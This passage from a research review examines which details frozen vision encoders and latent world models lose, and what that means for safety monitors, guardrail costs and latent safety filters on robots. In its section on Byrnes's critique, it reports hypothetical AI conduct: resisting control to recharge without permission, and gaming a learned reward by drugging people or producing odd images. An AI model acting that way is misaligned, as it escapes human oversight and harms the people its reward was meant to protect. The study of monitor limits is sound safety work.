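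Gu and colleagues also found that most of the information about actions is in a small part of the image. V-JEPA 2's features from the best 8 of 128 locations gave an $R^2$ of 0.55, compared with 0.59 for all 128 and 0.43 for features averaged over the image. Averaging can therefore obscure small details that the encoder has kept.

Averaging features over time also loses information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) used 5,000 eight-second clips from head-mounted cameras, half of which showed an object changing state, for example in shape or texture. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 detected these changes with an AUROC of 0.62 when features were averaged over the whole clip and 0.70 when they were kept separate for 32 moments. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random clip with a change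 higher than a random clip without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Tjitrahardja then trained a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A linear probe on these entries scored 0.75, so the frozen representation held information that the first probe couldn't extract, although the result comes from a single split of the data. Even with the higher score, a monitor for breakages and spills would miss many of them and raise many false alarms.

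### Fine visual detail

The best-known evidence of missing detail concerns CLIP. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large photograph collections for pairs of images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Most multimodal chatbots of the time answered both questions about a pair correctly less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

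The differences between the images fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues asked ten CLIP-type models to match pairs of images to the right captions. The best model matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly. Larger models and datasets clearly helped with only two groups, colour and the state of an object.

Tong and colleagues kept only image pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates, which makes CLIP look worse than DINOv2. The reverse search might well find images that CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses. *un²CLIP* (2025), which describes the pairs as chosen adversarially against the original CLIP, improved CLIP's scores on them by fine-tuning it.

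Captions are a simpler explanation for the failures than the regularizer. In CLIP, an image and its caption form the positive pair. If captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, encoding the direction hardly helps the model pick the right caption, whatever method prevents collapse.

Similar embeddings also don't prove that the whole encoder lost the difference. CLIP's image encoder produces one summary vector, which training compares with the caption, and a separate vector for each small patch of the image. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that reads 576 patch vectors from the same frozen encoder. The task was to match pairs of photographs to captions that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP got 1.9% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%, compared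 with 25% by chance.

Li and colleagues then trained a version of the chatbot that received only the summary vector. It got 8.7% of the pairs right, while a comparable version with all the patch vectors got 68.9%. The encoder had retained the positions of the objects, but mostly outside the summary. This resembles the gap between encoder and projector in SimCLR, where the loss also acts on only one of the outputs. A planner or monitor that receives only the summary would miss information that the encoder has.

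Access to the patch vectors raised the score on the CLIP-blind pairs only from 14% to 36%, so some of those details may be missing from the patches too. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) trained image generators on patch vectors from either CLIP or DINOv2. Sharper input images clearly improved the generated pictures with DINOv2 but not with CLIP, which suggests that CLIP's patch vectors hold little of the detail that blurring removes.

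Other results place the problem in the comparison of images with text. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a linear classifier could use CLIP's image embeddings to find an object that stood out only by its combination of features, such as a red sphere in a cluttered scene, but CLIP failed to match the same images to captions. *Sophon* (2026) used linear probes to read spatial direction from frozen encoders, with about 85% accuracy on the middle layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, the same as for CLIP. DINOv2 uses no negatives or captions, so encoders that prevent collapse in quite different ways can retain this feature equally well.

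The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), which trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear probes on the two models classified general categories about equally well, but CLIP was significantly better at telling apart visually similar ones. The paper attributes the difference to CLIP's use of captions, but the two models also had different regularizers.

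Together, these studies suggest that training on captions helps an encoder keep the details that captions mention. Captions often give a dog's breed but seldom the direction it faces. They may also repeat words that appear in an image. *RADIO1D* (2026) notes that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, does poorly at reading text in pictures, possibly because it is trained without captions. This would be a serious problem for a robot that has to obey written warnings.

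### Unfamiliar inputs

A safety system should notice when it meets something its training data didn't cover. Detectors often do this without labels, by measuring how far an input's representation lies from those of familiar inputs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this approach must fail under certain conditions, which they call label blindness. Suppose that each photograph of a face has two independent properties, the person's identity $x_1$ and expression $x_2$. The argument has four steps:

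1. The training task $y_1$ depends only on identity.
2. Training minimizes $I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1)$, where $z$ is the representation. It therefore keeps what the task needs and removes everything else. Information about expression would raise the first term without changing the second, so the best representation has $I(x_2; z) = 0$.
3. Suppose that the training set leaves out angry faces. Since expression and identity are independent, this doesn't change the distribution of identities, and the encoder still has no reason to record expressions.
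4. An angry face then gets the same distribution of representations as any other face. A detector that sees only $z$ can do no better than chance.

A classifier can't predict the expression accurately from a representation that holds little information about it. For two equally likely expressions, the classifier's error rate $e$ satisfies Fano's inequality, $H_b(e) \ge 1 - I(x_2; z)$, where $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $e$. If the representation holds 0.1 bits about the expression, any classifier that uses it has an error rate of at least about 32%.

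The second step is the weak point because Yang and colleagues assume that deep networks compress away whatever the task doesn't need, but the losses of VICReg, LeJEPA and SimCLR contain no term that rewards compression. Their anti-collapse terms reward variety instead, so an encoder with spare coordinates may record facial expressions. SimCLR's task isn't strictly independent of expression either, because two crops of one photograph usually show the same expression. But recording it helps little with the task once the encoder can recognize the face, as in the experiments on feature suppression. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and we need experiments to find out how close real encoders come to it.

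Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding a random quarter of each dataset's classes during training and then measuring how well detectors picked out images from the hidden classes. They call this adjacent detection because the unfamiliar images look much like the familiar ones. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. The table gives AUROC in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

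| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Filling in hidden regions | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, based on CLIP | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

SimCLR was close to guessing on expressions and cars. The two methods in the next rows did no better. One learns to recognize how far an image has been turned, and the other uses a diffusion model to restore missing squares. Neither needs an anti-collapse regularizer, so the regularizer can't be the general cause of the failures. Low resolution and the training pairs could both have contributed, because the networks trained on these datasets used images of only 64 × 64 pixels and SimCLR's distortions included colour changes and rotation.

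CLIPN's scores fit the earlier explanation about captions. Yang and colleagues point out that its training captions often name the make and model of a car, but images captioned with a word like "angry" may show a fist rather than a face.

A failed detector also doesn't prove that the encoder dropped the feature. The SimCLR scores in the table use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$S(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu),$$

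where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the familiar representations. It measures distance in units of the spread along each direction, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. But suppose that $z$ has 2,048 Gaussian coordinates and that an unfamiliar expression shifts it by three standard deviations along one direction. The score rises by about 9, while its normal variation from image to image has a standard deviation of 64. A probe for that direction could read the expression easily, yet the detector would almost always miss it.

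Detectors of the same kind work well on some large encoders. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to three sizes of frozen DINOv3. When the familiar and unfamiliar data were similar sets of small photographs with different categories, AUROC rose from 0.86 for the smallest encoder to 0.97 for the largest. On SSB-hard, a more difficult test, it rose from 0.71 to 0.87. A much more complex detector did no better on the largest encoder, so the quality of the representation mattered more than the choice of detector.

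These results show that label blindness isn't inevitable for everyday categories. They don't contradict the results on faces and cars, because Barkley and colleagues didn't run the adjacent test, in which familiar and unfamiliar images overlap much more. The researchers also varied the size of DINOv3 but not its regularizer. The largest encoder may also do well because its huge training set contained objects much like the supposedly unfamiliar ones. That overlap wouldn't help with a disease that appeared after training.

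### Rare groups and small signs

An encoder can detect unfamiliar inputs well on average and still fail on particular categories. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 detected such inputs better than CLIP in fine-grained tasks but performed poorly on certain categories. The paper suggests that these categories may have been rare in DINOv2's training data. Rarity could hurt detection because the encoder sees too few examples, or because a regularizer pushes it toward evenly sized groups, as in the pasted-digit experiment. Comparing finished encoders can't distinguish these two explanations.

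Almpanakis and Kreshuk's tests on medical images are more informative here because recall on rare classes rose when they changed how the regularizer was applied. But they trained their own encoders, so the size of the effect in a model like DINOv2 is unknown.

Encoders can also do worse on minority groups when a feature usually appears with something easier to recognize. If nearly all training photographs of cows show grass, an encoder may rely on the grass and represent a cow on a beach badly. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes growing evidence that self-supervised encoders are vulnerable to such correlations, and it measures accuracy on the worst-performing group as well as average accuracy. It discusses earlier remedies, including one that gives less weight to misleading examples and another that provides more varied training views.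 Both address the data or the training pairs and leave open what the regularizer contributes.

Large pretrained encoders can preserve some small warning signs well, such as defects in manufactured goods. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) looked for defects in photographs of industrial products, using one example image per product. With DINOv2 features, the method reached an AUROC of 95.2% at deciding whether an image showed a defect, and DINOv3 did best overall. CLIP was less effective, which the paper links to a lack of pixel-level information. DINO and CLIP differ in their training images and use of captions as well as in how they avoid collapse, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of collapse prevention.

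Encoders find it harder to tell a real object from an imitation. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) used CLIP to search a large image collection for either real objects or look-alikes, and the results often mixed the two. The same problem arises in face recognition systems that unlock doors or phones, since an attacker may hold a photograph or mask up to the camera.

*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested 24 frozen encoders by training linear probes to detect such attacks. MSN, the method that rewards equal use of its prototypes, performed near chance, and the paper concludes that not every self-supervised objective yields the features this task needs. One possible reason is MSN's preference for evenly sized groups. Another is that MSN learns by matching heavily masked images to complete ones, which may teach it to ignore the fine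 texture that distinguishes a printed photograph from a real face. The probes also read only a summary vector from most of the encoders, and large image patches can lose fine detail before any training loss is applied. Training MSN with and without its equal-use rule, on the same images and masks, would show how much of the failure comes from the regularizer.

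## Safety monitors and cost functions that read the learned state

If an encoder gives a printed photograph and a real face the same representation, a face-recognition lock that reads only that representation can't tell them apart. The same limit applies to any monitor, planner or cost function that reads only a world model's representation, also called its latent state.

### Two situations with one representation

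Suppose that a camera watches a factory press. In image $x$ the press is empty, and in image $x'$ an operator's hand is under it. If the encoder $f$ has dropped the hand, then

$$f(x) = f(x') = z.$$

A monitor that reads only $z$ gives the same output for both images, so it stops the press in both cases or in neither. Looking ahead doesn't help a planner, because the predictor starts from the same $z$ and so predicts the same future for both images under any given action. More labelled examples, a larger classifier or a heavier penalty for injuries won't help, since none of them changes $z$.

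The monitor's designer can still choose which mistake to make. Suppose the monitor lets the press run with probability $q$ whenever it receives $z$. It misses a fraction $q$ of the hands and stops a fraction $1-q$ of the harmless runs. These two error rates add to 1 for any $q$, whereas a perfect monitor's would add to 0.

If the representations of safe and unsafe situations overlap only partly, the overlap between their distributions sets the lowest possible total:

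$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \;\ge\; \int \min\big(p_{\text{safe}}(z),\, p_{\text{unsafe}}(z)\big)\,dz.$$

For example, the encoder might represent one in five images of a hand in the press the same way it represents images of an empty press. The overlap is then 0.2, and a monitor that never stops an empty press misses at least 20% of the hands.

A monitor with its own sensor, such as a light curtain in front of the press, avoids this limit. Memory can also help, but only if the hand changed an earlier representation.

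### Guardrail costs on predicted states

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an architecture whose behaviour depends on costs computed from the latent state. A perception module encodes the sensor data, a world model predicts how the state would change under a planned series of actions, and a cost module turns a current or predicted state into a single number. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is immutable. It might be high near a fire or when a robot wields a dangerous tool. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

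In the slides of a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun adds guardrail costs, which are fixed safety terms that apply to the whole predicted trajectory. With $g$ as the predictor, the planner looks for the actions that minimize

$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_t C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_0 = f(x), \quad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t).$$

LeCun wants such systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and writes that guardrails "can make them safe by construction". The design has an advantage over training on examples of good behaviour, because the planner checks the same guardrails every time it acts, whatever the task.

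The guardrails can respond only to what the state contains. If the state omits a hand under the press, $s_0$ is the same as for an empty press, so each plan's cost is unchanged and the planner chooses the same actions. The slides recommend learning the state with a JEPA and a regularizer such as VICReg, so the guardrails would rely on the kind of representation that can lose a moving obstacle, as happened in the video-game tests.

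LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems, and wants to prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. That safeguard wouldn't necessarily catch a missing feature. If an encoder records only a fixed background, its future states are perfectly predictable, so the model's uncertainty can be low even though the feature is missing.

The latent variable in the full JEPA could also help with unpredictable signals. It is an extra input to the predictor that holds information about the future that the present doesn't reveal. If it could stand for "red next" or "green next", the encoder could record a randomly changing light without raising the prediction loss, and the planner could prepare for the worse colour. But training also minimizes the information in the latent variable, so recording the light would still incur a penalty. LeCun lists a JEPA with a latent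 variable as unfinished work too.

### Byrnes's objection, and whether the cost sees pixels

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes objects that these would give a capable AI reasons to resist control. For example, an AI that needs a full battery would benefit from being able to recharge without anyone's permission.

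The 2022 paper also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when people nearby are joyful. Byrnes imagines building these by asking people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network on the ratings and freezing it inside the cost module. An AI could get a good score from this network by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by making videos with odd textures that the network rates highly. The planner searches for whatever scores best, so it tends to find situations that the network rates wrongly. The critic has a similar weakness with plans unlike anything in its training.

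One commenter on the post objected that the cost module receives latent variables, not raw sensor data. The 2022 paper supports this, describing the module's input as the state from the perception module or future states from the world model. Byrnes replied that the cost and the critic would still have to judge unfamiliar situations, although the cost might do so somewhat better. He also thought latent variables would create new difficulties, because people would struggle to label latent states as good or bad, and because the variables keep changing as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

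SIGReg does not determine which coordinate of an embedding holds which information. Swapping two coordinates in every embedding leaves both SIGReg's average value and the prediction loss unchanged, as long as the predictor changes to match. If further training made such a swap, a fixed cost function that read the distance to a fire from one of those coordinates would no longer respond to that distance, even though the state still encoded it.

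Another commenter suggested training networks to translate latent states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that the cost functions and their human overseers could keep up. That discussion led to a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which proposes changes to the architecture. A translator might make the state easier to label, but if the state omits a hand, the translator can't recover it.

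Whether a cost function reads pixels or latents therefore matters for missing features as well as for Byrnes's argument. A cost function that read the current image could respond to the hand even if the encoder had dropped it. It couldn't check planned actions this way, because a JEPA produces no future images. A decoder could generate them, but only from what the state contains.

Missing features and badly chosen cost functions are separate problems. Even a perfect cost function for injuries has no effect if the learned state omits the operator's hand, and a complete state doesn't protect the operator if no cost function penalizes injuries. After an accident, a probe can help distinguish the two problems. If it can detect the hand from the state, the fault lies in the prediction, the cost function or the planner.

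### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks another controller's proposed actions and overrides those that would lead to failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built filters that use only a world model's latent state. They labelled images as safe or failed and trained a classifier to give each latent state a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures.

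Detecting a failure is often too late to prevent it. Once a robot has yanked up the closed end of an open bag of sweets, they will spill whatever it does next. The filter therefore estimates a value for each state. For a predictor that gives a single outcome, this is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(g(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The maximum selects the safest action at each step, and the minimum keeps the worst score along the way. If $V(z)$ is negative, even the safest actions lead to failure. The team approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. When the robot runs, the filter allows a proposed action if the predicted next state's value is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise it substitutes its own safest action.

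In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The world model learned by reconstructing images from 2,000 random drives, and it also received the car's heading. The researchers compared the world model's filter with one that used the car's true position and heading, and checked both against an exact solution.

| Measure | Filter on latent state | Filter on true state |
|---|---|---|
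| F1 score for recognizing safe situations | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe situations judged safe, share of all | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe situations judged unsafe, share of all | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Starting points from which the car stayed safe | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The latent state evidently held almost everything the filter needed. But the obstacle stayed in the same place in every drive, so the state only had to record the car. The result doesn't show whether the encoder would retain information about a moving obstacle, as the games required.

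In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Here too, the world model learned by reconstruction. The filter cut the share of attempts that toppled a block from 36% to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one example, the filter predicted the fall 14 steps before the classifier detected the failure.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained a predictor to forecast frozen DINOv2 features, using data that included 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. When a poorly trained controller lifted the bag, the safety filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 trials to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet.

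The filter still worked with bags of other colours and a different tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two stiffer kinds of M&M's bag. The team suspects that the encoder represented these bags as similar and that the error came from the predictor, which had not learned how they move.

These tests provide little evidence about VICReg or SIGReg, because none of the world models used either regularizer. But the Skittles results suggest that DINOv2, which has its own safeguards against collapse, can keep enough detail for a useful filter.

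### What the sensor misses and what the encoder drops

A state can lack a hazard because the sensor never recorded it. Let $Y$ say whether a situation is safe, $X$ be the sensor data and $Z$ the encoder's output. The uncertainty about safety that remains after reading $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid Z) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{missing from the sensor data}} + \underbrace{I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)}_{\text{lost in the encoder}}.$$

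No encoder can reduce the sensor's part, whatever its regularizer.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied hazards that a colour camera shows poorly. They distinguished an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether the situation is unsafe now, from a prediction gap, where the observations reveal a failure once it happens but not in advance.

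To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C. Their world model was a version of Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing its observations. They trained it on either colour images alone or both colour and infrared images. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it 85% of the time.

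To test a prediction gap, the researchers had the robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. As with the Skittles, the world model predicted features from a pretrained encoder. One version used only colour images, and the other also used data from a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers let the robot spill rice in 50 trials and recorded the predicted risk just before each spill. The colour-only model predicted a risk below 20% in more than half of the trials, while the model with touch did so only once.

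Their diagnostic for estimation gaps trains a linear probe to predict the current safety label from an encoder's output. The label's entropy, $H(Y)$, minus the probe's cross-entropy loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the output and the label. They divide this bound by $H(Y)$, so 0 means the probe extracted no information about the label and 1 means it could predict the label perfectly.

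| Sensor data | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Wax: balanced accuracy | Rice: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.962 |
| Infrared or touch | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

For wax, the colour camera reaches 87% accuracy, but its information score is only 0.221. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, is also low. Because the probe reads the encoder's output, the low score could come from the sensor, the encoder or the probe. The sensor is the most likely cause, because wax changes its appearance only once it melts. Training a network directly on the colour images to detect overheating would help check this.

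The rice results show why this diagnostic can't find a prediction gap. The camera scores 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see, but a full bottle looks the same as an empty one until the rice comes out. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested the models' predictions 16 steps ahead. Overall F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch, but where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

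### Training with infrared and calibrating the risk

To repair the wax filter without putting an infrared camera on the working robot, the team trained a world model that received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information score was only 0.15, no better than before, because the extra training couldn't add temperature information to the colour images.

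The filter had apparently learned how to respond to overheating, but not how to tell when the wax was close to overheating. It intervened earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures. Kim and colleagues say they can't determine whether the improvement came from a better representation or from better predictions of what lifting does.

They also report that the new model's F1 score for predicting safety was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model that received infrared. That comparison is weak evidence because about 90% of the prediction test cases were safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would score about 0.947. The 20 successful lifts are much more convincing.

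For the rice, they didn't change the world model but changed the risk threshold at which the robot stops pouring. They set the threshold with conformal calibration, which uses past failures, in this case 50 recorded spills. They chose it so that the robot would wrongly continue pouring in about 12% of new cases like those spills. The threshold was a predicted risk of 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

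| Bottle | Poured, colour only | Poured, with touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring causes a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters prevented most spills, but the colour-only filter missed 14% of spills and stopped 82% of harmless pours. These two error rates add up to 96%, close to the 100% that any monitor would have if full and empty bottles had the same representation. For the filter with touch, the total was 54%. Calibration can trade misses for false alarms, but reducing both requires more information about the bottle.

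A filter can also adjust its caution while it runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter uses recent differences to form a range of plausible states and acts on the least safe of them. This could help when the model predicts states that are safer than the real ones. But if the encoder omits a hazard from the latent state, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly, and the filter won't become more cautious.

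*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how often safe and unsafe situations share a latent state. It compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier or projector on a frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's own loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the least overlap between safe and unsafe situations, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. This supports giving a monitor its own encoder rather than the planner's, although training on labels alone doesn't directly reward an encoder for preserving information about unlabelled hazards.

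### Information lost through compression

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and classifies failures by where safety-relevant information first goes wrong. If the encoder leaves an operator's hand out of the learned state, that is a state failure, even if the visible result is a bad plan. It's a planning failure if the state includes the hand but the planner ignores the risk. Either one can cause a collision, so the collision alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

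The survey uses the term state aliasing for an internal state that fails to distinguish different physical situations. This can happen because the sensor doesn't separate them, the encoder discards the difference, or the model makes poor use of earlier observations. Compression becomes a safety failure when it removes information needed to predict a hazard, even if enough remains to reconstruct the image or predict the average reward. This is a particular concern for reward-based remedies, because a feature that doesn't affect the reward may still matter for safety.

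Wang and colleagues also propose a test for whether an error matters to a decision. It compares two versions of a model to see whether they lead to different safety-relevant choices, such as which plans are feasible or which one ranks as safest. For the press, this would mean running the same planner on two encoders, one that encodes the hand and one that doesn't. If the planner stops the press with one and starts it with the other, the missing feature has changed a safety decision.

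Most evidence on dropped features does not show harm in use. The survey separates results about the model, its plans, its behaviour and its long-term operation. A probe's failure to find the cactus in a video game is evidence about the model. The wax and rice experiments are evidence about behaviour because they recorded what a real robot did. However, the information was missing mainly because of the camera. Evidence about operation would come from following a system in use and measuring, for example, how quickly it detects problems and whether it recovers.

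On compression, Wang and colleagues' survey relies on studies in which irrelevant visual detail disrupted an agent's performance. They accept these as evidence that the information a representation is trained to keep can differ from the information needed for control. They add that the studies don't establish which latent features encode a physical hazard outside controlled conditions, and that a distraction that lowers an agent's reward is not necessarily a safety violation. Outdated memories can also make a state misrepresent a hazard, but they find no measured link between such memories and operational harm.
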